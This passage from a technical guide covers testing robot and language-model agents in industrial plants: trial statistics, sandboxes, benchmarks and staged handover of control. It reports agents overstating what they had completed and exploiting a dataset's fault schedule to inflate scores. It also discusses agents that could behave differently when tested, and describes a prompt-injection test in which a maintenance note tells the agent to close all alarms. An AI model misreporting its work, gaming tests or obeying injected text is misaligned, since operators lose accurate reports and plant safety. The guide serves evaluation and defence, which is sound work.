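Testers should also count interventions, which are the times a person moves a part, restarts the robot or takes over by remote control. A trial that a person rescues counts as a failure. In continuous production, the useful measure is the average time between interventions, and estimating it takes a long run. Twelve interventions in 40 hours average one every 3.3 hours, but if they occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 1.9 hours to one every 6.5 hours. If there are no interventions, the 3/n bound applies.

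Cycle time can change which policy is better. Suppose policy A takes 30 seconds per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, while policy B takes 36 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time. If each failure stops the line for three minutes, A produces 88 good boards an hour and B produces 94. If recovery takes only 30 seconds, A produces 109 and B produces 98.

### Starting conditions and blind scoring

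A robot may succeed with a tray in one position and fail when someone moves the tray two centimetres. Testers can repeat a few fixed starting conditions or draw new ones at random from the range expected in production. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compared an early and a later version of a towel-folding policy from five starting conditions, with ten trials of each. Those 50 trials give good evidence about the five conditions and much less about any others. Random draws cover the range better, but one policy may get easier starting conditions than the other.

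The Toyota team avoided this problem by grouping trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy ran once from the same starting condition, in random order. Between runs, the tester restored the scene by matching the live camera picture to an overlay of the intended one. Because the policies took turns, changes in lighting during the day affected them all about equally.

The testers did not know which policy was running. A tester who knows, and expects the new policy to do better, may reset the scene more carefully for it or give it longer to finish. Blinding is difficult when the baseline is a conventionally programmed robot, because its movements look different. In that case, a second person who has not watched the robot can score the finished boards.

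Scoring also needs checking. Other staff at Toyota Research Institute re-scored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the original success result in 2.3% of them. An error of that size hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 50% and 80%, but it matters a great deal if the release criterion is 98%.

### How many trials a comparison needs

The number of trials depends mostly on the size of the difference. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of trials of each policy is

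n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal policies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For success rates of 80% and 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 trials of each policy.

| True success rates | Trials of each policy |
|---|---|
| 56% and 92% | 20 |
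| 70% and 90% | 60 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 95% and 98% | 590 |

At three minutes per trial, including the reset, 400 trials take 20 hours. Snyder and colleagues note that robotics researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting. With 50 trials of each policy, a team would detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 90% less than a third of the time. A policy that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials has a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about one in five to one in 25.

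These calculations apply to one trained version of each policy, so retraining requires new trials, even if only the training's random starting point changes.

### Stopping a trial early

Checking the results every ten trials and stopping once the difference is significant raises the false-positive rate, because an ordinary significance test is designed for a single check. With five evenly spaced checks, each at a nominal 5% error rate, the chance of declaring a difference between equal policies is about 14%. Adding more trials because the first batch was inconclusive causes the same problem.

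A sequential test allows for repeated checks. Snyder and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. The tester chooses an overall error limit, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials, such as 200 of each policy.
2. The method spreads the error limit evenly over the trials. By trial 50, the chance of a false declaration can be at most 1.25%.
3. Before the first trial, a computer works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each point. It checks the error limit against policies with equal success rates, because these are the hardest case.
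4. After each pair of trials, the tester looks up the two counts and either declares a winner or continues.

In the towel test, the early policy succeeded in 56% of trials and the later one in 92%. The method could have settled the comparison after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the chosen maximum, so more than half of the 50 were unnecessary. In two other comparisons, which involved putting a carrot on a plate, the success rates were 59% and 68% in one and 68% and 76% in the other. Neither produced a decision after 100 trials of each policy, but this is not evidence that the policies were equally good. The researchers estimate that, if those were the true rates, the maximum would have to be 500.

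The saving applies to the comparison but not to every release criterion. If a new policy beats the baseline after 20 trials and has never failed, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so a team that requires 95% success has to run more trials.

### Changed objects and surroundings

Robots in production encounter new part colours, worn trays and clutter, so some trials should use objects absent from training. Snyder and colleagues ran one spill-cleaning policy with a white towel and a short blue mug, then with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. Success fell from 80% to 28%, a difference that 8 to 13 trials of each set would have been enough to show. Since both objects changed together, the trials do not show which one caused the failures. Changing one thing at a time takes longer but lets engineers identify what to fix.

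A badly chosen comparison can also make an effect look smaller. In the first carrot comparison, the same policy ran in two settings. Other objects were on the worktop in 20% of trials in one setting and 40% in the other. If the nine-point difference in success rate was real and due to those objects, their presence lowered the success rate by 45 points, since the share of trials with objects differed by only 20 points (45 × 0.2 = 9). About 15 trials with the objects and 15 without them would have been enough to detect an effect that large.

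Robots still need separate trials under normal conditions. The Toyota team found that pretraining helped more under changed conditions. The pretrained and fine-tuned policy was clearly better than one trained on a single task in 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and in 10 of 16 under changed ones. But in one task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot never left its initial position in 89 of 200 runs under normal conditions. This fault did not appear under changed conditions.

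### Sandboxes and permissions for language-model agents

A sandbox is a copy of the plant's software in which an agent can act without affecting the plant. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's version, which contains 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air-handling units, 4,200 work orders, and specialist agents for tasks such as forecasting and finding likely faults. Everything runs in a software container, so each test can start from the same state.

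Tools in a sandbox for a particular plant should have the same names, data formats and error messages as the real ones. If the agent changes setpoints, the sandbox also needs a simulated process that responds, such as Naug and colleagues' simulation of the Frontier cooling system. They fine-tune a language model to imitate a reinforcement-learning controller and to explain its actions in ordinary language. A convincing explanation is no evidence that the model's settings were right, but a tester can run those settings in the simulation and measure the resulting temperatures.

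Each tool should have its own permission. An agent might read sensor history freely, draft work orders, and change a setpoint only after an operator approves it, but have no access to alarm settings. Software outside the model has to enforce these rules, because a model that misinterprets its task may also fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. NVIDIA's factory design includes a separate component that enforces access policies. Testers should log in with the agent's credentials and try every forbidden action themselves, since the agent might not attempt one until long after release.

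### Checking the result and not the agent's report

Suppose the task is to raise an urgent work order for a leaking pump. The test should compare the work-order database before and after the run, and ignore the agent's closing message. The agent passes if there is exactly one new order, with the right pump and priority, and no other record has changed.

In an automated search of 881 runs, Patel, Zhou and colleagues found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, avoid this problem by requiring each agent to deliver a working program that predicts faults, wear or remaining life. The agent has two hours to build it, using data from some machines. An evaluator then runs the program on machines the agent has never seen, and a program that doesn't run scores zero.

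A diagnosis leaves no database record to compare, so the tester needs cases where the cause is known, such as a planted fault or an old incident that technicians confirmed. Many benchmarks use another language model as the judge. IBM's researchers compared several possible judges with four experts on 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts only 69% of the time, so the researchers chose Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed more often. But it was also one of the seven models under test, so a different judge would have been safer.

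Exact checks are possible for more tasks than one might expect. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites Gaia2, a general benchmark whose software compares the content, order and timing of an agent's actions with a reference written by people. On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs the software accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs.

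### Faulty and hostile inputs

Plant data contain gaps, stuck readings and inconsistent names, and the agent may read text that an outsider wrote. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a supplier's manual or a maintenance note as if it were an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

| Problem | Illustrative test | Required result |
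|---|---|---|
| Insufficient data | The chiller was off in the week before the requested forecast | No forecast, and a correct reason |
| Frozen sensor | The temperature has not changed for six hours | A report of the suspect sensor; no change of setpoint |
| Tool failure | The database saves a work order but returns an error | One order, not two |
| Different wording | The request names "Unit-CHX-06" instead of "Chiller 6" | The same answer as for the usual name |
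| Hostile text | A maintenance note tells the reader to close all alarms | Every alarm still open |

The first test comes from AssetOpsBench. One chiller's power readings were zero for days, and the correct answer is that a forecast is impossible. The fourth comes from Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, who also suggest paraphrasing the request, expressing its dates differently and adding irrelevant details. An agent that passes only with the original wording may have learned the wording instead of the task.

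Testers should vary hostile messages and where they appear, because blocking one version is weak evidence that the agent will block the next. The agent's permissions limit the damage when an attack works. For example, an agent without permission to close alarms cannot carry out a hostile note's instruction to close them.

### Success on every run

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time sounds dependable, but if runs are independent, its chance of 20 successes in a row is only

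0.95²⁰ = 0.36

An agent needs a success rate of about 99.5% per run to have a 90% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The same arithmetic applies to a single job with 20 steps if each step has a 5% chance of an uncorrected error.

The average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Two agents can both average 95% when one fails 5% of the time on every task and the other always succeeds on 19 tasks and always fails on the twentieth. The first would succeed three times in a row on about 86% of tasks, and the second on 95%. The second agent is also easier to manage, because the plant can give the twentieth task to a person. Testers have to run each task several times to tell the two agents apart.

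AssetOpsBench uses pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 3, that is 56/120, or 47%. Pass@k instead counts a task as solved if any of the *k* runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but not an agent whose first attempt changes a setpoint.

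Language-model agents need repeated trials even when the model's randomness is set to zero. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used that setting and still ran each task three times, because hosted models can return different answers to identical requests. A supplier's update can also change the answers. A full run of the paper's 99 maintenance tasks costs $20 to $50, so 20 repetitions cost at most about $1,000, far less than a similar number of robot trials.

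### Results on industrial benchmarks

The first AssetOpsBench results are now mostly dated, but they show that a score measures the whole system, including its tools and instructions. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had the highest score, completing 65% of tasks when it called the specialist agents one at a time. It completed 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. Allowing the specialist agents to ask for clarification raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 59% to 66%, just above GPT-4.1's best. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark has grown from 141 tasks to 467 and finds that failures cluster where an agent must count across documents or combine several data sources.

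In PHMForge, an agent uses 39 tools that run published maintenance algorithms. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. Without the specialised tools, Opus completed 25%. In most failures, the agent made correct tool calls in the wrong order.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) compares 29 models with nine practitioners on 40 maintenance questions. The best model answered 80% correctly, the best practitioner 67.5%, and the average practitioner 45%. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the best model is about 65% to 90%, which includes the best practitioner's score. The paper does not claim that models match certified specialists.

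Chen and colleagues have the most recent results, from September and October 2026. Their NextUnit-Bench scores a predictor by the share of a simple baseline's error that it removes. GPT-6 Astra removed an average of 43% over 24 datasets, while conventional software that selects models automatically removed less than 20%.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Best published result | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
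| AssetOpsBench (2025) | Answers operators' questions from plant data | 66% of tasks | Llama 4 Maverick, with clarification allowed |
| PHMForge (2026) | Chooses and runs maintenance tools | 80.8% of tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| DiagnosticIQ (2026) | Answers maintenance questions | 80% of 40 questions | Best of 29 models |
| NextUnit-Bench (2026) | Builds a predictor for unseen machines | 43% of baseline error removed | GPT-6 Astra |

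The scores measure different things, so their order in the table does not show which job is harder. The first two probably understate what current models can do. None of them shows how often an agent would succeed with a particular plant's tools and faults. To measure that, the plant's owner needs a private set of tasks.

Averages also hide unreliable results on individual machines. When Chen and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark, no leading agent's average changed by more than 1.2 points, but two runs of the same agent on one dataset could differ by more than 30 points. Nearly one in ten of Astra's runs produced a predictor worse than the baseline. A plant that asks an agent for one predictor gets the result of a single run, so it should test that predictor before using it.

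### Test tasks in the training data

A public test may be in a model's training data, and the model can then recall the answer. Chen and colleagues hid the names of their datasets, but Astra identified 22 of the 24 from the task documents alone. To check whether memory explained Astra's score, they compared its lead over the automatic model-selection software on famous and obscure datasets. Astra led by 23 points on the famous ones and 24 on five obscure ones. This is fairly good evidence that memorised answers were not the main cause, although five datasets is a small sample. An owner can avoid most of this doubt by testing with unpublished incidents from the plant.

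Agents can also exploit the way a dataset was made. In one set of air-handling data, faults began on the same schedule in every unit, so agents could predict them from the date and time alone. Most of the leading agents did so. Testing on held-out units did not reveal this, because those units followed the same schedule. When the researchers shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less. A plant's own records can contain similar patterns, for example if technicians always log faults at the end of a shift.

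### Unrepresentative tasks and weak graders

Success on one kind of equipment may not carry over to another. In the PHMForge benchmark, task completion fell from 84.1% on familiar equipment to 42.7% when the agent moved from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors. The benchmark's developers revised or removed every task that a human expert could not solve with the available tools. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an agent notices when its tools are inadequate, which it will sometimes need to do in a plant.

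A competition based on AssetOpsBench shows that results from a small test can be misleading. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares teams' scores on 11 public tasks with their scores on 11 hidden ones. Among 13 entries that changed how agents carry out a plan, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.13, so doing well on the public tasks did not predict doing well on the hidden ones. The leader on the public tasks completed 8 of them but only 5 of the hidden tasks.

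The organisers conclude that public scores do not predict hidden performance. With only 11 tasks, however, chance alone could explain much of the mismatch. A score of 8 out of 11 has a 95% interval of 43% to 90%, which includes every score in the example. The public and hidden rankings could therefore disagree this much even if some teams' agents were better than others. Either way, 11 tasks are too few to choose between agents for release.

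The organisers also took each team's best public submission, which favours lucky attempts. Among 20 entries that changed how agents plan, the average score fell from 54% on public tasks to 43% on hidden ones. A developer who adjusts an agent after every test run creates the same bias, so the tasks used for the release decision should stay hidden until the agent is final.

The grader can be wrong. One part of the competition's score was supposed to count for 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. In the original AssetOpsBench tests, GPT-4.1 completed the most tasks according to the judge but had the lowest score on a measure of how closely its wording matched a reference. Training an agent to raise that second score would mainly teach it to write like the reference. Before relying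 on a grader, testers should give it wrong answers that sound confident, correct answers in unusual words, and empty answers.

### Agents that behave differently under test

An agent may also behave differently when its inputs show that it is being tested. Conventional software has been designed to do this. In 2015, US regulators found that software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only then. Road measurements had shown higher emissions than the tests. A learned agent could learn to do the same without anyone intending it, for example if training rewarded caution mainly in situations that resemble tests.

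Current models can recognise test material. Chen and colleagues could read the reasoning of two of their agents, and in about two-thirds of runs these agents named the source of the data. Those runs did not score detectably higher than the others. This gives some reassurance that recognising the data did not inflate the prediction scores, but such scores do not measure conduct, such as whether an agent asks for approval before changing a record.

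Testers can remove obvious clues that a task is a test, such as dates from 2020, equipment names from public benchmarks, and tools that never fail. The best source of realistic tasks is recent production work, copied into the sandbox with its original formats and errors. Testers still cannot be sure they have removed every clue.

A partial remedy is to compare the agent's behaviour in tests with production records, using behaviours that software can count in both, such as requests for approval, tool calls per task, and attempts at forbidden actions. Suppose an agent asks for approval in 30 of 100 test tasks but in only 12 of 100 similar production tasks. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 29, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the production tasks may have been easier. To check, the team can rerun the 100 production tasks in the sandbox, with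 the plant data as they were at the time. If the agent now asks for approval in about 30 of them, the difference comes from the setting rather than the tasks.

These records exist only after the agent has handled live work, usually in shadow or advisory mode at the earliest. They also contain little evidence about rare behaviour, and an agent that behaves the same way in shadow mode as in tests will appear consistent until it has real control.

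## Handing over control in stages

Simulation, plant records and shadow mode all test the agent without letting its decisions affect the plant. Only live operation can provide the remaining evidence, so a team hands over control in small steps and decides in advance what would end each step. As Jang and colleagues point out, releasing a bad policy can cause safety violations, while staying with the fallback only means losing some performance. The team should therefore require strong evidence to move to the next step but very little to go back.

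### From advice to full control

In advisory mode the agent can recommend any action it may later control, because a person checks each one before entering it. Advisory mode suits slow decisions best. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a recommendation system that Google introduced in 2016. Its data-centre operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. An agent that chooses 12 values every five minutes, like the one Google later tested with Trane, could require nearly 3,500 manual entries a day. To reduce that number, the agent can advise once an hour. Operators could also accept a whole set of values with one click, but that makes it easier to accept advice without reading it.

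The normal shift can run this stage if an engineer reviews every rejected recommendation within a day. The stage should last until each crew has handled a few hundred recommendations. The agent can move to the next stage when the accepted recommendations have kept the plant within its limits and the engineers understand why operators rejected the rest. The agent should return to shadow mode after any dangerous recommendation.

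Before an agent takes control of the real plant, a team can rehearse closed-loop control on a simulation that follows the plant. ICALEPCS's *Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control* (2023) describes this step for a model predictive controller. Live process data drove the simulation while the controller controlled it in closed loop.

In limited closed loop, the agent directly controls a small part of the plant, with tight limits on each change. One operator should be assigned only to watch it, and an engineer who knows the agent should be on site. The team should set a minimum number of weeks, load changes, equipment starts and fallback rehearsals for this stage. It then widens one limit at a time, because if it adds night operation and a second chiller in the same week, it cannot tell which caused a new problem.

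In full closed loop, the normal shift supervises the agent and an engineer is on call. If weather affects the plant, the first year should count as a trial.

Rolling back can mean three things, and each needs its own rule:

- Any operator can return control to the fallback at once, without asking permission.
- The engineer in charge moves the agent back a stage after repeated fallbacks, or after one that nobody can explain.
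- A change to the policy sends it back to simulation.

### Limiting what the agent can do

| Limit | Example | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Four of 11 cooling units | Control without other units to help |
| Hours | Weekdays, 08:00 to 16:00 | Nights, weekends and early starts |
| Range of action | Setpoints within 1 °F of the existing rules' choice | Larger moves, and probably most of the savings |
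| Operating state | Loads of 300 to 600 tons | Behaviour at peak and very low load |

At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated agents control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that it introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core process. According to the company's initial figures, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. The company had not yet finished its detailed evaluation.

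Gamble and Gao write that when Google moved from AI advice to direct AI control, it restricted the agent to a narrower operating range, accepted smaller savings as a result, and planned to widen the range later.

The agent's own reward estimates can also determine which operating states it controls. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024), the agent takes over only the states where it estimates a higher reward than the existing controller would earn, and its share grows as it learns. It will also take over states where its estimate is too high, so a plant should confirm each expansion with measured results. Any boundary also needs separate entry and exit values. If the agent takes over above 320 tons and hands back control below 300, control will not switch back and forth when the load hovers around 310.

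Some decisions are better kept out of the agent's control. Luo and colleagues limited each chiller to one start or stop in two hours, but their agent's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so they used hand-written rules to set how many chillers to run.

The limit on speed depends on how long it takes to stop the agent. If *d* is the distance between the normal value and the limit, the agent should change the value no faster than

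r = d / (time to notice + time to switch + time for the plant to respond)

Suppose chilled water is normally at 42 °F and must stay below 45 °F. If staff need 10 minutes to notice a problem and 5 minutes to switch controllers, and the plant then takes 15 minutes to respond, the agent can move the setpoint by at most 3 °F in those 30 minutes, or 0.5 °F per 5-minute step.

Smoothing the agent's outputs also slows it down. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent each cooling unit the average of the policy's latest five outputs. With a decision every five minutes, a jump from 40% to 90% fan speed reaches the fan as five steps of 10 points, and the last arrives 20 minutes after the first. The same delay applies when servers suddenly heat up and need the extra cooling immediately, so urgent commands need to bypass the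 average.

### Switching controllers and rehearsing the fallback

Switching between controllers can itself disturb the plant. Suppose the agent holds a valve at 40% while the idle fallback PID loop still calculates its own output. The loop cannot correct the error it measures, so its integral term keeps growing and its output may reach 70%. When the loop takes over, the valve jumps 30 percentage points.

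Output tracking prevents this. While the agent is in control, the idle loop continually resets its integral term to

Ki·∫e dt = u_actual − Kp·e − Kd·de/dt

so that its output always equals the command the valve is actually receiving. After the switch it starts from 40% and adjusts from there. Ai-OPs' *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a vendor's manual, combines output tracking with a selector that shows operators which controller is active. The selector should allow agent control only while the model is in a good state and its connection works.

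The agent needs a similar adjustment when it takes over. If it averages its latest five outputs and four of them are still zero, a fan that should run at 60% receives a command of 12%. Replacing those zeros with the baseline's recent commands avoids the drop. A smooth start is wrong in an emergency, however. If the agent has closed a cooling valve while the equipment overheats, the fallback must be able to open it quickly.

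Teams should rehearse the fallback before each stage and several times during it. They can have an operator switch the agent off, disconnect its server, freeze its output and simulate a limit breach. Some rehearsals should start from conditions the agent typically creates, such as a nearly empty storage tank, because the old rules may never have had to recover from them. Teams should record how long the fallback took to gain control and how far each temperature moved. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after every handover to let the previous controller's effects fade, so it makes sense to keep watching for about that long.

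After a real fallback, someone should find the cause before switching the agent back on, instead of letting it resume by itself as the Darmstadt agent did.

### The ENEOS distillation column

An agent at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through every stage from simulation to routine production. The figures come from ENEOS and its supplier Yokogawa, and the fullest account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, is sponsored coverage.

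The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional and advanced process control had failed to automate the job. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said the team did not want to replace controls that already worked. The team looked for a process that needed frequent operator actions, had useful data and a clear objective, and could affect quality and energy use.

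The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the agent on it. They then checked the agent's behaviour against past data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they returned it to training. According to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (Chemical Processing, 2023), written by a Yokogawa vice president, the method also includes checking the connections to safety and alarm systems before the agent takes live control.

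For the next six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and entered the accepted valve settings by hand. If the advice came as often as their own adjustments had, they reviewed about 17,500 recommendations. The slow pace of adjustments made such a long advisory stage practical.

The agent then controlled the valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Software limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional operation. According to Chemical Processing, the trial would succeed if the agent had full control for at least 30 days before a scheduled shutdown. The run lasted 35 days and ended for that shutdown, so nobody chose its length after seeing the results. Control Global reports that operators never took over manually and that all product met specification, but 35 days is too short to rule out a failure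 that happens every few weeks.

The operators were less comfortable than this record suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the agent, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued without a takeover, so they were evidently told to leave it on, and the absence of takeovers depended partly on that answer. In a trial, an operator who is worried enough to phone should be able to stop the agent first and explain afterwards, and the team should log each case.

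The trial resumed after the shutdown and ran for almost another year. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, which addressed the main weakness of a 35-day winter run. ENEOS formally adopted the agent in March 2023. Control Global reports that by Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, the agent had been in production for more than four years without model-related problems.

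The companies' accounts differ on which agent this was. According to the 2023 announcement, the "same AI control model" continued to work after changes to the plant during the shutdown. Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. If the later account is right, the 35 days and the following year were tests of different policies, so a team could not add their hours together.

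A footnote to the 2023 announcement defines the reported 40% steam saving relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the column's steam. The baseline is manual control, whose results varied with the operator's skill. The long period in production is better evidence than the percentage, because the plant could have switched the agent off at any time. It does not give a failure rate, because the claim does not include how often operators intervened.

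### From four cooling units to all of them

Zhan and colleagues had less freedom when they tested their agent in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The agent set the fan speed and water valve of each cooling unit it controlled. The operator allowed it only four units at first, then six, and finally all 11 in Room A and all 10 in Room B. The researchers report no safety violations and an efficiency gain of 14% to 21% over more than 2,000 hours of tests in 2024.

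The measure is the electricity used by the cooling units divided by the electricity used by the servers. The results table compares every agent period with the same two periods of PID control, which took place on 5 and 6 May and lasted 14 hours in total.

| Units under the agent | Agent's periods in 2024 | Gain, Room A | Gain, Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7, 8 and 9 May, 6.5 to 7.5 hours each | 15% to 18% | 14% |
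| 6 | 23 to 29 September | 16% | 16% |
| All | A: 11 to 12 November (24 hours); B: 30 October to 1 November (55 hours) | 21% | 20% |

The best figure compares one day in November with a few hours in May. Server loads were similar, but matching on load does not account for other differences between the periods. Two other tests compared periods much closer together. In Room B, the agent controlled four units for 14 days in June, and the PID controllers ran them for the next 14. Cooling used less electricity under the agent at every server load. In the autumn, when the agent took over all the units in each room, consumption also fell compared with the hours just before. A real saving is therefore likely, but its size under full control is uncertain.

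The table contains only 79 hours with the agent controlling every unit, so the 2,000-hour total does not show how long full control ran without a violation. The gains also did not grow in proportion to the number of units. In Room A, handing over the last seven units added only three to six percentage points to the gain from the first four. Scaling up the four-unit gain in proportion to the number of units would have greatly overestimated the gain from full control.

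### Problems that early stages can hide

Operators filter out bad advice. Suppose they reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and ten of the 50 would have overheated the water. The plant's records show no overheating, but in closed loop the agent would carry out all ten. At one decision an hour, the water would overheat about every four days. The team should log each recommendation before the operator responds and count the dangerous ones as failures even if nobody followed them.

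Operator approval can also stop working as a filter. CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed. A very high acceptance rate may mean that the advice is good or that operators aren't reading it. To find out which, trainers can plant 20 wrong recommendations in a simulator exercise. If the crew catches only 12, its approval adds less safety than the procedure assumes.

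In a partial trial, equipment outside the agent's control can compensate for its mistakes. If four cooling units under an agent supply 20 kW too little cooling, seven neighbouring units can make up the difference by supplying about 3 kW more each. The room stays cool and the agent appears safe, but under full control no conventional units would remain to compensate. Engineers should record the other units' output and compare it with their output under the baseline at similar load. They should also measure electricity for the whole room, as Zhan and colleagues appear to have done, so that any extra electricity the neighbouring units use is subtracted from the agent's savings. A short, closely monitored test with the neighbouring units' output held fixed shows what the agent can do alone.

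An agent may get through a stage without problems only because nothing difficult happened. If a chiller trips ten times a year at random, a four-week stage has a 46% chance of including no trips. The conditions for advancing should therefore require specific events, such as five large load changes and three chiller stops. If these do not happen on their own, the team can schedule them when the building can tolerate a disturbance.

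Staff can become less able to take over while the agent's record improves. At ENEOS, an operator who adjusted the two valves every 15 minutes largely lost that practice once the agent took over, although manual control was the fallback. CISA lists the loss of manual operating skills among the risks of AI in plants. The remedy is to schedule regular shifts without the agent and measure how quickly and accurately each crew takes over. Comparing the results with a test from before the trial shows whether crews have become less able to do so. If they have, the team should provide more practice before extending the agent's hours.

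Some interactions appear only at full scale. Suppose ten server rooms share one chilled-water system, and an agent in each room saves fan power by opening the water valves further. One agent would barely affect the water pressure, but all ten together may push the pumps to their limit. Each valve then delivers less water, so every agent opens its valves further. Zhan and colleagues' agent did tend to slow the fans and open the valves. When it took over all the units in a room, the researchers checked the shared pumps' speed and the incoming water temperature and found no significant change. This was the right check, but it did not cover the chillers' electricity use, and two rooms may be too few to strain a large water system.

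A plant can reduce this risk by simulating full control first, adding equipment in small steps and setting limits on shared quantities such as pump speed. When several agents work together, as at Fadhili, each new one changes the conditions for those already running, so the team should also repeat some of the existing agents' tests.

### Illustrative gates for a chiller plant

The gates below are an invented example for an office campus with three chillers. The agent chooses each chiller's water temperature and how many pumps run, and the existing rules remain installed as the fallback. The numbers would need adjusting to a real plant's hazards.

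| | Advisory | Limited closed loop | Extended closed loop | Full closed loop, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All three chillers; 200 to 900 tons | One chiller; weekdays 08:00 to 16:00; 300 to 600 tons | Two chillers; first days, then nights; 200 to 750 tons | All three chillers; all hours; 200 to 900 tons |
| Limits on change | Within 2 °F of the rules' choice; one recommendation an hour | Within 1 °F of the rules' choice; 0.5 °F per five minutes | Within 2 °F of the rules' choice; 0.5 °F per five minutes | Any permitted setpoint; 0.5 °F per five minutes |
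| Staffing | Normal shift; an engineer reviews rejections daily | One operator only watches the agent; engineer on site | Normal shift; engineer can arrive within 30 minutes | Normal shift; engineer on call; one shift a month without the agent for each crew |
| Minimum duration | Six weeks, with 200 recommendations for each crew | Four weeks, with ten load changes above 100 tons | Eight weeks, with three chiller stops | 12 months, including the hottest and coldest weeks |
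| Advance when | No recommendation, accepted or rejected, was dangerous | Ten fallback rehearsals kept the water below 45 °F | The third chiller worked no harder than under the rules at similar load | The agent met every release criterion in each season |
| Go back a stage when | Any recommendation was dangerous, or a crew missed more than a quarter of planted errors | Two fallbacks occurred in a week, or one had no known cause | The same, or shared pumps ran at full speed for 30 minutes | The same, or a crew could no longer take over within five minutes |

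In every closed-loop stage, software returns control to the rules if the supply water stays above 44.5 °F for five minutes, and any operator can do so at any time. An interlock trip suspends the trial until an investigation is complete.

Suppose that in the fifth week of the extended stage, two hot evenings push the load to 740 tons and the software returns control to the rules both times. The water never reaches 45 °F, so the agent has broken no outcome limit and the team may want to continue. Under the gate, the agent must still go back to controlling one chiller during daytime hours. The engineers then find in the logs that the third chiller, which the rules controlled, had been running close to its maximum for most of the week because the agent was putting too little load on the other two. They retrain the policy and test it again in simulation, on records and in shadow mode. It then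 starts its six weeks of advisory mode over.

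## A/B tests against the existing controller

An agent can pass every gate of a staged handover without being better than the rules it would replace. To find out whether it is better, a team needs an A/B test, which compares results under the existing controller (A, the baseline) with results under the agent (B).

### Why a plant cannot be split like a website

An A/B test on a website shows each visitor one of two versions at random. With thousands of visitors, the two groups are nearly identical on average, and the version one visitor sees hardly affects anyone else. A chiller plant has one water loop and one cooling load, so only one controller can run it at a time. Splitting the plant between the agent and the existing controller doesn't solve the problem, because the parts affect each other. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, describe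 the same problem in ride-hailing, where testing new fares on some drivers can change what the other drivers do, so companies treat a whole city as a single unit.

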